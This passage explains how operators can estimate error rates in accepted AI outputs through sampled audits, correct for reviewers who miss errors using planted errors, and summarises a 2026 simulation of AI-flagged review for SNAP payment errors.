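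Finding four errors in 500 suggests an error rate of 0.8%, or about 760 errors among the accepted outputs, with a 95% interval of about 200 to 1,900. Even if the sample contained no errors, up to about 0.6% of the accepted outputs, or nearly 600, could be wrong. An operator who audits every week can combine the samples to get a narrower range, as long as the model and its inputs stay much the same. Sampling high-stakes outputs more heavily also helps, provided the operator corrects the estimate for the unequal chances of selection.

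Reviewers miss errors in audits too, so audits undercount them. If reviewers recognize only 37% of the errors they read, as people did with Sonnet's errors, a sample containing four errors will appear to contain one or two. The operator can correct the estimate using the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a related policy for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. One version reviews only the cases that an AI system flags, and the other adds ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases. When the AI system flagged all the errors it could in principle detect, 21 jurisdictions met their target with flagged cases alone and 27 with ordinary review added. When it flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. With flagging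 held at 80% and the reviewers' success in correcting flagged errors lowered to 60%, the numbers were 17 and 24.
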